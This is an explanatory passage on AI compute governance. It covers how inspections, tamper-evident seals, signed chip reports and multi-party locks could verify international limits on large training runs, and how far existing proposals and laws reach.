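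Quick detection is feasible for the largest training runs. Meta's Llama 3 run, for example, lasted at least 54 days, so inspectors who came every month would have at least one chance to catch a secret run of that length. Inspectors would have less time to catch a run if AI systems sped up AI research, because a lead of a few weeks might then grow too large for the other side to close.

Aarne and Petrie concede that an agreement based only on verification would become dangerous if a short violation could bring a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe. Writing in April 2025, they didn't find such a violation very plausible. If countries could check on each other almost continuously, a violator might have only hours to finish.

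Seals alone can't provide such continuous checks, because a broken seal goes unnoticed until someone inspects it. Signed reports from the chips could, because the other side would know almost at once if a chip stopped sending them. But if a government had extracted the chip's private key, it could keep sending false reports until the next inspection.

Tamper evidence therefore seems adequate for limiting large training runs, provided that governments have decided in advance how they would respond to a violation. It is much less suitable for controlling a dangerous model that already exists, because a government could put the model to a forbidden use within minutes of abandoning the agreement. A lock that enforced the rules would control such a model better if it held, but a government with a secret way around the lock could break the rules while the others remained bound.

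### Has any government adopted such a lock?

In April 2026 Ansari rated multi-party control as speculative, the lowest of four grades of readiness, and reported that nobody had implemented a detailed design for sharing the power to disable chips among governments. Ansari expected the equipment for a multilateral treaty to take at least six to eight years to develop and deploy. The European Union, the United States and Britain also lacked simpler tools. All three had relied on developers to report how much computing they used, and had no independent technical way to check the figures.

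The proposals mostly describe what governments would need if they wanted an agreement. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) outline a worldwide "pause button" for AI in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. The pause button would combine limits built into chips, expiring licences, a chip register and controls on production. They say they don't assume governments are willing to do this or that the technology is mature.

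*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes giving governments a reason to join by letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of AI. That might persuade countries that have to buy their chips abroad. It would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and the pressure on China would weaken as Chinese chips improved.

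The Chip Security Act, which came much closer to becoming law, would not limit the US government, because it does not cover chips in American data centres.
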